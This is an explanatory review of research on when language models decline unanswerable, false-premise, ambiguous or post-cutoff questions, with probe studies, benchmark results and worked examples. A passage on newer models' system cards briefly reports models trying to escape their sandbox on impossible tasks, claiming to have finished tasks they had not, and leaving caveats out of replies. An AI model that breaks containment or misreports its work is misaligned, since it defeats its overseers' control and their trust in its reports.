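Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, looked more closely at the doubts that models express in their reasoning. They tested five open reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Most of their questions came from SUM, a set of competition maths problems altered to be unanswerable, for example by deleting a key fact or the question itself. They told the models to make no assumptions of their own and to reply "I don't know", with a reason, if information was missing. Each model could write up to 10,000 tokens.

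Liu and colleagues sorted the results into three categories. In a correct abstention, the model said "I don't know". In a "hallucinated answer", it invented the missing information. For example, in a problem about the savings from buying an appliance through a television advertisement, one model made up a $9.99 handling charge. In "cognitive fixation", the model reached the token limit without concluding anything. One model, asked to compute an expression containing an operation that the problem didn't define, repeatedly raised the possibility that information was missing, then tried another interpretation.

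On the 284 unanswerable problems in the SUM test set, R1-Distill-Llama-8B abstained 17 percent of the time, invented an answer 28 percent of the time and ran out of tokens 55 percent of the time. The figures for the more recent Qwen3-8B were 47, 17 and 36 percent. In both models, most failures to abstain happened because the model ran out of tokens. A user would have waited a long time and received nothing, which is less likely to mislead than a false answer would be.

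To see whether the models had found the gap, Liu and colleagues interrupted their reasoning at intervals and asked for an answer. In more than half of the cases that would have run out of tokens, the model answered "I don't know" at least once. It did so less often in cases that ended with an invented answer. Because a model might say "I don't know" by chance, the researchers also asked it to explain why the question was unanswerable, and the explanations were often correct. But this request tells the model that something is missing, so a correct explanation shows only that it can locate a gap when told there is one, not that it noticed the gap unprompted.

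Internal activations provide better evidence, because reading them with a probe gives the model no hint. Liu and colleagues trained probes on 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable problems. The probes became more accurate as the reasoning progressed, and by the end most were right on more than 80 percent of new problems. The unanswerable problems are edited versions of answerable ones, so a probe might partly detect awkward wording. Even so, the models' computations contained information about answerability that their replies often didn't reflect.

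### A fix that acts during the reasoning

Liu and colleagues used the probe to intervene, checking the model's activations at the end of each stretch of reasoning. When the probe gives a high enough probability that the problem is unanswerable, the system inserts a strict instruction to stop and reply "I don't know" if the reasoning depends on anything undefined or missing. The system also lets the model end its reasoning early. This requires access to the model's activations but no retraining.

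The table shows the results as percentages before and after the intervention. UMWP is a set of easier word problems. The researchers used 300 unanswerable and 300 answerable problems from it.

| Model | Abstained on unanswerable SUM problems | Solved answerable SUM problems | Abstained on unanswerable UMWP problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9 → 60.9 | 62.0 → 60.9 | 30.7 → 54.7 |
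| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1 → 73.9 | 69.7 → 67.3 | 47.7 → 77.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0 → 74.3 | 70.4 → 68.0 | 49.7 → 60.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2 → 75.3 | 60.9 → 61.6 | 80.0 → 87.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2 → 78.2 | 66.6 → 65.0 | 82.3 → 92.7 |

Most of the additional abstentions came with a correct explanation. After the intervention, R1-Distill-Llama-8B abstained on 60.9 percent of the unanswerable SUM problems, up from 16.9 percent, and correctly explained what was wrong with 53.2 percent of them, up from 14.4 percent.

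The instruction helped more than the early stop. When Liu and colleagues kept the early stop but removed the instruction, Qwen3-8B invented answers to 30 percent of the unanswerable problems, compared with 17 percent when they used neither. Stopping the reasoning early kept the model from running out of tokens, but in many of those cases it gave a false answer instead. A developer who limits reasoning to save money could see the same increase in invented answers.

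### What do tests of newer models show?

The models in both studies are old or small. For the leading models of 2026, much of the evidence comes from system cards, the documents in which developers describe their tests of a new model. Each developer chooses its own tests and often changes them between models, so it's hard to follow one measure over time.

In Anthropic's test of false premises, Claude Mythos Preview, its April 2026 model, rejected them in 80 percent of cases, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of the model's system card. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected them in 76 percent of cases, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 in 57 percent. Anthropic had made the test harder, so these results can't be compared with those in earlier system cards.

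The same card covered what Anthropic calls input hallucination, where a model claims to have a tool it doesn't have or invents the contents of a missing input. An input can be missing because, for example, a person asks for a summary but forgets to attach the file.

By September, Anthropic had changed its approach. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, one model with two levels of safeguards, has no separate test of false premises or missing files in its section on honesty. It measures input hallucination, which here means misrepresenting files, tool output or earlier messages, as part of an automated audit. In the audit, other models put the new one through about 4,100 simulated investigations and score its behavior. Mythos 5.1 hallucinated inputs significantly less than previous Claude models, and it less often claimed to have finished a task that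 it hadn't. These scores measure how often and how badly a model misbehaves across many scenarios, most of which contain no missing file, so they don't give the probability that it will admit that a file is missing.

Agents, which are models that carry out work with software tools, face a similar problem when a task is impossible. They should report that the task can't be done. In some of Anthropic's audit scenarios, a model could complete its task only by breaking out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Models sometimes tried to break out instead of stopping, though none succeeded during the audit. Mythos 5.1 tried about as often as Claude Opus 5 and significantly less often than Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says the company has since broadened its alignment testing to cover impossible tasks.

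Weak evidence suggests that large models can also omit a doubt that their computations contain, as Liu and colleagues' small models did. Anthropic studied an early version of Mythos 5.1 with a tool that describes internal activations in ordinary language. In some transcripts, the descriptions indicated an important caveat that was missing from the reply. Anthropic had picked these transcripts because its monitoring flagged them as concerning, so the finding can't show how common such omissions are.

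### Unknown facts and the hallucination rate

Many developers and journalists cite AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall from the company Artificial Analysis, as a measure of whether models decline to answer questions when they lack the information. Its questions cover 41 topics, and models respond without web search or documents. A grader marks each reply as right, wrong or an abstention.

Two scores use these counts in different ways. Suppose a model gives *C* right answers, *W* wrong answers and *A* abstentions on *N* questions. The net score subtracts the wrong answers from the right ones and counts abstentions as zero. The hallucination rate looks only at the questions that the model didn't get right, and gives the share that it answered wrongly instead of declining:

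$$\text{net score} = \frac{C - W}{N} \qquad\qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{W}{W + A}$$

The table applies them to four imaginary models, each of which faces 100 questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 50 | 20 | 30 | 0.30 | 40% |
| Bold | 50 | 45 | 5 | 0.05 | 90% |
| Knowledgeable | 80 | 10 | 10 | 0.70 | 50% |
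| Silent | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0% |

The bold model's rate of 90 percent means that when it lacks the right answer, it almost always gives a wrong one, not that nine in ten of all its answers are false. The knowledgeable model gives half as many wrong answers as the cautious one but has a higher hallucination rate, because it has so few questions left to decline. The number of wrong answers is the better measure of how often a model will mislead someone, while the hallucination rate is more useful for judging how it behaves when it doesn't know the answer.

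Real models show the same contrast. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 57 percent of the questions correctly, the highest share at that time, but its hallucination rate was 86 percent. It therefore answered about 37 percent of all the questions wrongly and declined about 6 percent, for a net score near 0.20. The hallucination rate was 36 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 50 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The education company DeepLearning.AI reported in *Behold Mythos!* (2026) that in June Claude Fable 5 ranked first for accuracy and on the index that balances right answers against wrong ones, but only 15th for avoiding hallucination.

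In September 2026, Anthropic reported a net score of 0.57 for Mythos 5.1 on the public part of the test. This is a different measure from GPT-5.5's accuracy of 57 percent. A net score of 0.57 means that at least 57 percent of answers were right and at most 21.5 percent were wrong. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Mythos 5, though within the margin of error, and above all other Claude models. It abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones.

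Every question in AA-Omniscience has a correct answer, unlike those in a test of unanswerable questions. A developer can raise a model's net score by teaching it more facts, without changing how it handles questions it can't answer. More facts wouldn't help a model calculate a dose for a dog whose weight the user hasn't given. A model could also learn to decline obscure history questions and still make up the dog's weight to calculate the dose. High scores on AA-Omniscience are therefore weak evidence of how a model handles AbstentionBench's questions, and vice versa.

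### What does declining more often cost?

The silent model in the table never misleads anyone, but it is useless because it answers nothing. Any method that increases abstention could also make a model decline questions it could have answered, so a study needs to report results on answerable questions too.

In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the method lowered accuracy on answerable problems by at most about 2.5 percentage points across the five models, while abstention on the unanswerable SUM problems rose by 24 to 53 points. A cruder version triggered the instruction whenever the model output "I don't know" at an interruption, instead of relying on the probe. With R1-Distill-Llama-8B, this version lowered accuracy on answerable problems by 3.8 points, compared with 1.1 for the probe-based method, and raised abstention on unanswerable ones by less.

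These figures come from tests in which half the questions were unanswerable. The share may be much lower in ordinary use, which would make a small loss of accuracy on answerable questions matter more. Suppose 5 percent of questions are unanswerable, and a method raises abstention on those by 40 points but lowers accuracy on the rest by 2.5 points. For every 1,000 questions, the model would decline 20 more of the unanswerable ones and give about 24 fewer right answers. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a false answer does.

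Developers usually report over-refusal, but not in the sense of declining answerable questions. Anthropic defines it as refusing requests that, on balance, are unlikely to cause harm, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model rarely over-refused benign requests. A model can do very well on that measure and still say "I don't know" to questions it would have answered correctly.

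AA-Omniscience doesn't count those lost answers either, since it scores every abstention as zero. Testers could measure them by requiring the model to guess at each question it declined. Comparing Mythos 5 with Mythos 5.1 gives a rough estimate. The net score barely changed, so right and wrong answers must have increased by about the same amount. If the two models know roughly the same facts, Mythos 5.1 was right on about half of the additional questions it answered. That may be an improvement for someone who will check the answers anyway, but Mythos 5's abstentions were better for someone who won't check and who loses more from a wrong answer than they gain from a right one.

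## Can confidence tell an unanswerable question from a hard one?

When a model declines to answer some questions, it loses fewer correct answers if it chooses the right questions to decline. The usual method is to measure the model's confidence in its answer and decline when that confidence is low. But confidence is low both on questions that have no answer and on hard questions that a search or a stronger model might answer.

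### Right, wrong and unanswerable

Wagner compared the two cases in five open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, using questions from SelfAware without accompanying documents. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023) introduced SelfAware, which has 1,032 unanswerable questions and 2,337 answerable ones with similar meanings. The unanswerable questions were drawn from 2,858 candidates on websites such as Quora, and only those that all three annotators judged unanswerable were kept.

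Each model gave short answers to 150 questions of each kind (120 of each for one model). Wagner sorted the questions into those the model answered correctly, those it answered wrongly and those that were unanswerable. The models got only 28 to 42 percent of the answerable questions right, which left many wrong answers to compare with the unanswerable questions.

Wagner measured answer confidence with two numbers, the average log-probability of the answer's tokens and the entropy of the first token. Wagner trained a simple classifier on these numbers, and a probe of the same type on the model's activations at the end of the prompt, before the model wrote anything. The table shows the AUROC of both on held-out questions, as well as P(IK), which Wagner obtained by asking the model directly.

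| Model | Confidence: right or wrong | Confidence: answerable or not | P(IK): answerable or not | Probe: right or wrong | Probe: answerable or not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.99 |

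Confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones fairly well in four of the models, but it was a poor guide to whether a question had an answer. Gemma's confidence, for example, averaged 0.77 standard deviations above the mean on right answers, 0.23 below on wrong answers and 0.05 below on unanswerable questions. The last two are too close to tell apart in a sample of this size. The probe's answerability score separated unanswerable questions, which averaged −0.90, from answerable ones, but it was nearly the same for right answers (0.90) and wrong answers (0.86).

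The figures of 0.54 to 0.67 are close to what one would expect if confidence couldn't separate hard questions from unanswerable ones at all. Suppose a model gets a share *a* of the answerable questions right, and its confidence ranks a right answer above an unanswerable question 80 percent of the time but ranks wrong answers and unanswerable questions at random. Then

$$\text{AUROC} = 0.8\,a + 0.5\,(1-a)$$

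This gives 0.61 at 35 percent accuracy and 0.77 at 90 percent accuracy, although the model is no better at telling a hard question from an unanswerable one. A stronger model could score higher on this test only because fewer of the questions are hard for it.

The probe's training labels put right and wrong answers in one group, which might be why it treats them alike. To check this, Wagner trained it only on correctly answered and unanswerable questions. It still separated wrong answers from unanswerable questions, with an AUROC of 0.97 or 0.98 in every model.

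One weakness of Wagner's confidence test is that it treats a question as unanswerable whatever the model replies, so justified confidence in the reply "nobody knows" counts against confidence as a signal. An earlier study, *Uncertainty-Based Abstention in LLMs Improves Safety and Reduces Hallucinations* (2024), also used SelfAware and found that hedging in the reply distinguished unanswerable questions better than statistical measures of uncertainty. A filter based on hedging caught nearly 50 percent of the unanswerable questions while wrongly rejecting 10 percent of the answerable ones.

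### How much of the signal is in the wording?

The probes' near-perfect scores are due in large part to the test set. Wagner trained a classifier only on the word counts of each question, without using a language model, and it reached 0.87. According to *Abstain-R1* (2026), the answerable questions come from the factual datasets SQuAD, HotpotQA and TriviaQA, while many of the unanswerable ones concern philosophy, imagined futures or matters of taste. A classifier can learn that difference in subject without learning anything about answerability. The best P(IK) result in the table, 0.88, is about the same as the word-count classifier's score.

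To reduce this problem, Wagner wrote factual questions about invented countries and matched them with the same questions about well-known real ones. This test used only Gemma 2 2B. The probe trained on SelfAware scored 0.76 on the new questions, and a probe trained on the new questions scored 0.64 on SelfAware. Both scores are well below the original 0.98, so only some of what the probes detect carries over between questions with little vocabulary in common.

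Answer confidence did better than the transferred probe here, at 0.90. Wagner attributes this to the model being less confident about names it recognizes as fictional. The choice of real countries may also have helped, because questions about famous countries are easy. The test therefore compares easy questions with unanswerable ones, which confidence should separate well even if it can't tell hard questions from unanswerable ones.

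Confidence did not reliably identify countries that were real but obscure, such as Nauru and the Comoros. In tests of two small models on capitals, languages and currencies, output uncertainty identified the obscure countries with an AUROC of 0.42 to 0.55, compared with 0.80 to 1.00 for activation signals. Wagner chose the obscure countries in advance by prominence, so the activation signal could partly reflect fame. But it still reached 0.96 in a subset of 30 countries where a measure of prominence did no better than chance.

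### False premises in real questions

*CREPE* (Yu, Min and colleagues, 2022) offers a fairer comparison because its questions with and without false premises come from the same forum. It marks the false premises and supplies corrections. Wagner drew 500 questions of each kind, and word counts distinguished them with an AUROC of only 0.59. The table gives the range of AUROC across the five models on both test sets.

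| Signal | SelfAware | CREPE |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier using answer confidence | 0.54–0.67 | 0.50–0.58 |
| P(True), after answering | 0.62–0.78 | 0.54–0.58 |
| P(IK), before answering | 0.59–0.88 | 0.54–0.66 |
| Asking whether the premise is false | not reported | 0.43–0.67 |
| Words in the question | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.97–0.99 | 0.69–0.73 |
| Difference between average activations | not reported | 0.74–0.78 |
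| Probe trained on SelfAware | – | 0.65–0.70 |

On CREPE, answer confidence barely distinguished questions with false premises from sound ones. Asking directly about the premise helped somewhat in four models, which scored 0.64 to 0.67, but not in Qwen2.5-3B, which classified nearly every question as sound. Qwen2.5-7B gave sound premises an average probability of 0.93 of being sound, and false premises 0.84.

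The internal signals did better, but part of their lead comes from training on CREPE itself. The probe trained only on SelfAware beat the direct question by no more than 0.03 in the four models that handled that question reasonably well, and in Gemma it did slightly worse. A developer without labelled examples of false premises would therefore gain little by using a probe instead of asking the model directly.

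Knowledge also limits every method here, because a model usually has to know the relevant fact to notice that a question assumes something untrue. Yu and colleagues found that question-answering systems could identify a question's presuppositions moderately well but struggled to judge whether they were correct, largely because the systems had trouble finding evidence. A question with a false premise about an obscure subject is therefore also a hard question, and a model may miss the false premise because it lacks the fact, even if it is good at recognizing unanswerable questions in general.

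### Telling a model to challenge false premises

If a model can recognize some false premises, an instruction might get it to point them out. Wagner tested this with Llama-3.1-8B on 120 questions with false premises and 120 sound ones. Under an ordinary prompt, the model never explicitly challenged a false premise. When Wagner told it to briefly point out any false assumption instead of answering, it challenged 74 percent of the false premises but also 57 percent of the sound questions. In one case it wrongly claimed that Neosporin, an antibiotic ointment, isn't an antibiotic. Qwen2.5-7B did worse, challenging 76 percent of the false premises and 78 percent of the sound questions.

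On CREPE, the instruction mainly made the two models more willing to object. This looks different from AbstentionBench, where a system prompt increased abstention without a significant loss of precision. AbstentionBench tested mostly larger models, and many of its questions had visible signs of being unanswerable.

Wagner then used a probe to decide which questions should get the instruction. The probe had not been trained on these questions, and it selected about 35 percent of them. With this selection, Llama challenged 42 percent of the false premises and 14 percent of the sound questions. When a random 35 percent got the instruction instead, Llama challenged 26 percent of the false premises and 20 percent of the sound questions.

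The paper's own figures show a smaller gain than the rough tripling in the precision of challenges that it describes. With equal numbers of sound and unsound questions, the share of justified challenges rose from 56 percent when every question got the instruction to 75 percent with the probe. At CREPE's natural rate of one false premise in four questions, the share would rise from about 30 to 50 percent, so half of the model's challenges would still be unjustified.

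A model can be right to challenge a premise and still give a wrong correction. When every question came with the instruction, an automated comparison with CREPE's annotations confirmed the corrections for 47 percent of the questions with false premises for Llama and 61 percent for Qwen. Some of the rest were confident errors, and others were probably good corrections that the comparison missed because of their wording.

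### Two thresholds instead of one

Since confidence and answerability are different signals, Wagner proposes a separate threshold for each. The system answers only if the probe's answerability score $s_A$ and the answer-confidence score $s_C$ are both high enough:

$$\text{answer if } s_A \ge \tau_A \text{ and } s_C \ge \tau_C$$

A question about the meaning of life might pass a confidence check but fail an answerability check, while an obscure trivia question would do the opposite. The aim is to keep as many right answers as possible while answering at most 15 percent of the unanswerable questions and staying within a loose limit of 50 percent of the wrong answers the model would otherwise give.

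Wagner chose the thresholds on one part of the data and checked both limits on another. The check uses an upper bound on each error rate, so that a lucky result in a small sample isn't enough to pass. For example, Llama-3.1-8B with two thresholds answered none of 41 unanswerable questions. The bound is the error rate *p* at which such a clean result would have only a 5 percent chance:

$$(1-p)^{41} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.07$$

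The table shows the percentage of right answers each system kept on a third part of the data, and whether it passed the check. The last column shows a system that learned to merge the two scores.

| Model (right answers in the test) | Confidence only | Answerability only | Two thresholds | Merged score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B (8) | 12, passed | 50 | 62 | 88, passed |
| Qwen2.5-3B (8) | 38 | 12 | 75 | 75 |
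| Qwen2.5-7B (11) | 27, passed | 55, passed | 100 | 73 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (16) | 31, passed | 44, passed | 75, passed | 81, passed |
| Qwen2.5-14B (17) | 41 | 35, passed | 47, passed | 47 |

For Llama-3.1-8B, two thresholds kept 12 of the 16 right answers (75 percent), and a single confidence threshold kept 5 (31 percent). The difference is large, but it comes from only 16 answers. When Wagner repeated the procedure with 100 random divisions of the data, the Llama system with two thresholds passed 68 times and kept an average of 59 percent of the right answers. Wagner also claims that two thresholds were the only method to pass on Qwen2.5-14B, but the paper's results show that the answerability threshold passed too.

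The merged score kept slightly more of Llama's right answers, but separate thresholds let a developer set and report a limit for each kind of error. If too many unanswerable questions get through, the developer can raise one threshold without changing the other.

These results also depend on SelfAware, where the probe is almost perfect. On CREPE, Wagner set a single threshold on the probe's score so that the model would answer at most 15 percent of the questions with false premises. Four of the five models met this limit, but they answered only 9 to 25 percent of the questions without false premises, which would make them of little use to most people.

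### Can a probe show what a model knows?

Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) had already found that activations contain information about answerability, in *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, and Wagner doesn't claim the discovery. They studied three older open models with 11 to 30 billion parameters, using questions that came with a passage that might or might not contain the answer. Under an ordinary prompt, probes trained on 800 examples classified the questions with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 76 to 90 percent, while the models' own replies scored between 6 and 46 percent. Adding a hint that a question might be unanswerable raised the replies' scores to between 54 and 92 percent but made the models somewhat less accurate on answerable questions.

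A probe can detect information that a model never uses, so Slobodkin and colleagues also took one model, Flan-UL2, and deleted the part of its activations from which a linear classifier could read the information. The model's F1 at recognizing unanswerable questions fell from 50 to 31. This is better evidence than a probe's accuracy because it shows that the information affected the model's replies.

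Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, used a simpler method on Llama-3-8B and Gemma-3-12B. They averaged a model's activations over unanswerable questions and subtracted the average over answerable ones:

$$\mathbf{v} = \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{unanswerable}} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{answerable}}$$

The result is a direction in the space of activations. The further a new question's activations lie along it, the more likely the question is to be unanswerable. Lavi and colleagues derived directions from questions that came with passages and tested them on questions without passages. When they adjusted the threshold for each new dataset, F1 was 71 to 79 percent on SelfAware and 59 to 62 percent on CREPE. Without that adjustment, F1 was 46 to 57 percent on SelfAware and 36 to 46 percent on CREPE. Wagner found the same large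 gap between the two datasets.

Lavi and colleagues also added the direction to the activations while the models ran. At the highest strength, the models declined 97 percent of the unanswerable questions and 95 percent of the answerable ones. The direction therefore controls whether a model declines, but adding it doesn't make the model better at choosing when to decline. The effect is also partly due to the selection method, since the researchers had picked, from many candidates, the direction that most increased the probability of the reply "unanswerable".

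A probe's accuracy alone shows only that a classifier trained on labelled examples can extract a distinction from the activations. The activations also encode the question, so the distinction may already be visible in the question's text. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) therefore counts a probe as evidence of internal information only to the extent that it beats a classifier given features of the prompt, such as its length, subject, keywords and any year it mentions. Wagner's probes pass a version of this test on CREPE, scoring 0.69 to 0.73 against 0.59 for word counts. But word counts are a weak baseline, and a classifier that represents the text better might close some of the gap.

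Studies of other properties show how much the measured benefit of using a model's activations depends on the baseline. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), adding activations to token probabilities appeared to raise the AUROC for predicting correct answers by 0.15, but the gain fell to about 0.05 once the baseline included six simple features of the question. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) used a probe to predict when misleading shortcuts would affect a model's answers to physics problems. The probe beat text classifiers, but its lead of 0.033 over an entropy-based measure was well within the margin of error.

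Wording doesn't fully explain the probes' accuracy, however. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trained probes to recognize which capabilities a request calls for, then tested them on requests with misleading wording. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probe's accuracy fell from 94 to 60 percent, while the accuracy of a classifier based on word counts fell from 83 to 39 percent.

A probe that detects unanswerable questions therefore doesn't show that the model "knows" they are unanswerable. The probe learned the distinction from hundreds of labelled examples, which the model didn't have when it wrote its reply. The claim is more reasonable if the signal also works on unfamiliar kinds of question, if it beats good text classifiers, and if removing it changes the model's behavior. Even then, the model may answer unanswerable questions, as Liu and colleagues found with reasoning models.

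### Questions with several meanings or several answers

Ambiguous questions can produce even more misplaced confidence than hard ones. For *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) wrote 539 sets of three related questions. One question in each set had a single correct answer, another had several acceptable answers, and the third lacked a detail needed to understand it. They tested 16 measures of uncertainty on five models, including Llama-3.3-70B and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, both larger than any of Wagner's.

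When a question was ambiguous, the models almost never asked for clarification. They picked one interpretation and answered it, often consistently across repeated attempts. In the results shown for Gemma-3-12B, measured uncertainty was lower on ambiguous questions than on clear questions that the model got wrong. A system that sent the least confident answers for review would therefore tend to miss the ambiguous questions.

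Questions with several good answers caused the opposite error. If *N* answers are equally good and the model divides its probability evenly among them, each gets 1/*N*, and the usual measure of uncertainty is

$$-\log \frac{1}{N} = \log N$$

A model asked to name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War might give each a probability of 0.5, which would look like uncertainty even though the model could name both.

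Goloburda and colleagues scored each measure by how well it picked out bad answers to discard, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Stated confidence scored an average of 0.61 on questions with one answer, 0.42 when the test included ambiguous questions, and 0.26 on questions with several good answers. Scores varied widely between models. For Llama-3.3-70B, stated confidence was the best of the 16 measures when some of the questions were ambiguous, but did very badly when several answers were acceptable.

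*From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) proposes estimating ambiguity from the possible interpretations of a question instead of from the model's answers, so that gaps in the model's knowledge affect the estimate less. The paper reports better detection with less computation.

### Asking the model what the problem is

A model could also state why it can't answer. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, tested this in 18 models with UA-Bench, a set of more than 3,500 questions. Without a search tool or documents, the models had to answer, reply "data uncertain" if the question was ambiguous or incomplete, or reply "model uncertain" if the question was sound but beyond their ability. The unanswerable questions came from SelfAware and from maths problems with missing conditions, and the answerable ones were difficult factual questions and olympiad maths.

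Ren and colleagues computed an F1 score for each label, using the unanswerable questions and the answerable ones that the model failed. Let *d* be the share of unanswerable questions that a model labels "data uncertain", and *e* the share of failed answerable questions that it gives the same label. Their formula then simplifies to

$$F_1 = \frac{2d}{1+d+e}$$

A model that always chose "data uncertain" would have *d* = *e* = 1 and score 67 percent on that label and zero on "model uncertain". The table compares some of the results with that strategy. Each cell gives the scores for "data uncertain" and "model uncertain", in that order.

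| Model | Factual questions | Maths questions |
|---|---|---|
| Always blames the question | 67 / 0 | 67 / 0 |
| Qwen3-8B, without reasoning | 70 / 4 | 73 / 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72 / 29 | 58 / 71 |
| GPT-4o | 78 / 67 | 82 / 81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74 / 67 | 83 / 87 |
| GPT-5 mini | 70 / 49 | 60 / 90 |
| Qwen3-235B, without reasoning | 73 / 53 | 70 / 85 |
| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | 68 / 41 | 68 / 0 |

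Scores of around 70 percent for "data uncertain" are barely better than a model would get by giving every question that label. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 did better on both labels, which suggests that some models can partly separate the two cases when asked. Newer models have since replaced all those in the table.

Ren and colleagues report that reasoning often made models worse at signalling their limits. They tested five Qwen3 models in both reasoning and non-reasoning versions. In maths, the reasoning version had a lower "model uncertain" score for all five, but on factual questions it had a higher score for three. GPT-5 mini, also a reasoning model, had the best maths score on this label, so reasoning doesn't always have this effect.

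UA-Bench shares a weakness with SelfAware. Its answerable and unanswerable questions come from different datasets, so a model could get some of the labels right by recognizing a philosophical question or an olympiad problem, without judging whether it could solve it. The paper's examples of mistakes are still informative. One question asked what joke someone had removed from Wikipedia's page on dragons on a leap day before 2008. The question is specific and the answer can be looked up, but models that didn't know it often called the question vague or unverifiable. A system that acted on that label would ask the user for clarification instead of searching the page's history.

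## What happens to accuracy and confidence on events after the cutoff?

Language models are usually much less accurate on questions about events after their knowledge cutoff than on questions about earlier events, but their confidence tends to fall by less than their accuracy. The meaning of high confidence depends on the task.

| Task | Example, for a model whose training data ends in mid-2024 | What high confidence would mean |
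|---|---|---|
| Recalling a new event | Which film won Best Picture in March 2025? | Probably a mistake, since nothing in the training data settles the answer |
| Answering about a changed fact | Who is president of the United States? | The model has a clear record of the old answer |
| Forecasting | Will the S&P 500 be above 6,050 on June 13, 2025? | Possibly justified, if such forecasts come true as often as the model claims |

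A model without a search tool can't know the answer to the question about the film or the one about the stock index, because neither answer is in its training data. But the fact about the film is already public, so a suitable reply is that the event is too recent for the model to know about. Someone who asks for a forecast wants a probability, and a model that declined every such question would be useless as a forecaster.

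### New events in ConfabQA

Vladimir Kazei built ConfabQA, a test of 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema, for *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*. Some questions cover well-known facts from before the cutoff, some cover obscure facts from the same period, and the rest cover later facts. A typical obscure question is who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony.

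The main model was Qwen3-1.7B, a very small open model, run with its reasoning mode off. It answered without documents, then graded its own replies as right, wrong or a refusal. A Google research tool with web search regraded all the replies, and its grades mostly matched the model's but were stricter.

| Questions | Right | Refused | Wrong | Accuracy | Mean log-probability per token | As a probability |
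|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known, older (143) | 89 | 0 | 54 | 62.2% | −0.120 | 0.89 |
| Obscure, older (153) | 51 | 0 | 102 | 33.3% | −0.149 | 0.86 |
| Post-cutoff (488) | 95 | 147 | 246 | 19.5% | −0.145 | 0.87 |

The last column is the exponential of the one before it and gives the typical probability of a token in the reply. Accuracy was 43 points lower on post-cutoff questions than on well-known ones, but the token probability was only about 2 points lower. The token probability was slightly higher on post-cutoff questions than on obscure ones, although accuracy was 14 points lower.

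Part of the explanation is that 147 of the 488 post-cutoff replies were refusals. Most opened with a stock phrase about the model's knowledge cutoff. Such phrases are predictable, so their tokens have high probabilities and raise the average. The refusals also lower accuracy, since they count as failures. Of the 341 questions the model tried to answer, it got 95 right, or 28 percent, not far below its 33 percent on obscure older facts.

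If the refusals had a typical token probability of 0.95, the other 341 replies would have one of about 0.83. That is a bigger drop from 0.89 than the table shows, but it is still small given that the model's accuracy on attempted answers fell by more than half.

### Refusals that depend on the date

Qwen3-1.7B refused none of the 296 older questions, although it got 156 of them wrong. Nearly every post-cutoff question includes a year, and Kazei concludes that the model refused because of the date, not because it lacked the fact. Its refusals therefore signaled that a question was about recent events, but did not prevent false answers about old, obscure subjects.

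Other small models handled post-cutoff questions very differently. Llama 3.2 3B answered only one of the 488 correctly and refused 475 of the others. Gemma 2 2B refused less often than Llama and more often than Qwen. All three had an overall accuracy of 30 to 32 percent but differed in how often they refused recent questions, probably because of their later training. Refusal rates after the measured cutoff varied just as widely in *LLMLagBench* (2025), from 13 percent for Gemma 3 4B to 99 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

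Kazei also tested whether Qwen could correctly answer the questions it refused. Just before the model began to reply, he shifted its activations away from the pattern typical of refusals. Of 30 questions it had refused, it now answered 77 percent incorrectly and still refused 17 percent, so it had been right to refuse most of them.

A push in the opposite direction made nearly all of 30 wrong replies begin with refusal wording, but only 30 percent were actually refusals. In the others, the model still gave an answer. A reply that begins with "As of 2024" therefore isn't necessarily a refusal.

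These results come mostly from one very small model, and the questions have known faults. The dataset's stated cutoff is September 2024, but 107 of the 488 post-cutoff questions concern facts dated earlier. An automated audit, which nobody has checked, flagged 22 more serious errors and 43 ambiguous questions.

The science questions are especially doubtful. Qwen answered 42 percent of the new ones correctly but only 29 percent of the old ones, apparently because its later training included news about companies such as OpenAI and SpaceX. Without the science questions, accuracy would fall from 55 percent before the cutoff to 12 percent after it, a steeper fall than in the full set.

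### How a test can confuse "wrong" with "recent"

ConfabQA includes obscure older questions so that a question's date alone doesn't reliably predict the model's errors. Suppose a test has 100 easy questions about old facts, of which a model gets 90 right, and 100 questions about new facts, of which it gets 10 right. A rule that predicts an error if the question mentions 2025, and a correct answer otherwise, would be right 180 times out of 200 without using any information about the model.

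A probe trained on this test could reach the same score just by detecting the year. In ConfabQA, classifiers using only features of the question could tell post-cutoff questions from older ones with about 95 percent accuracy.

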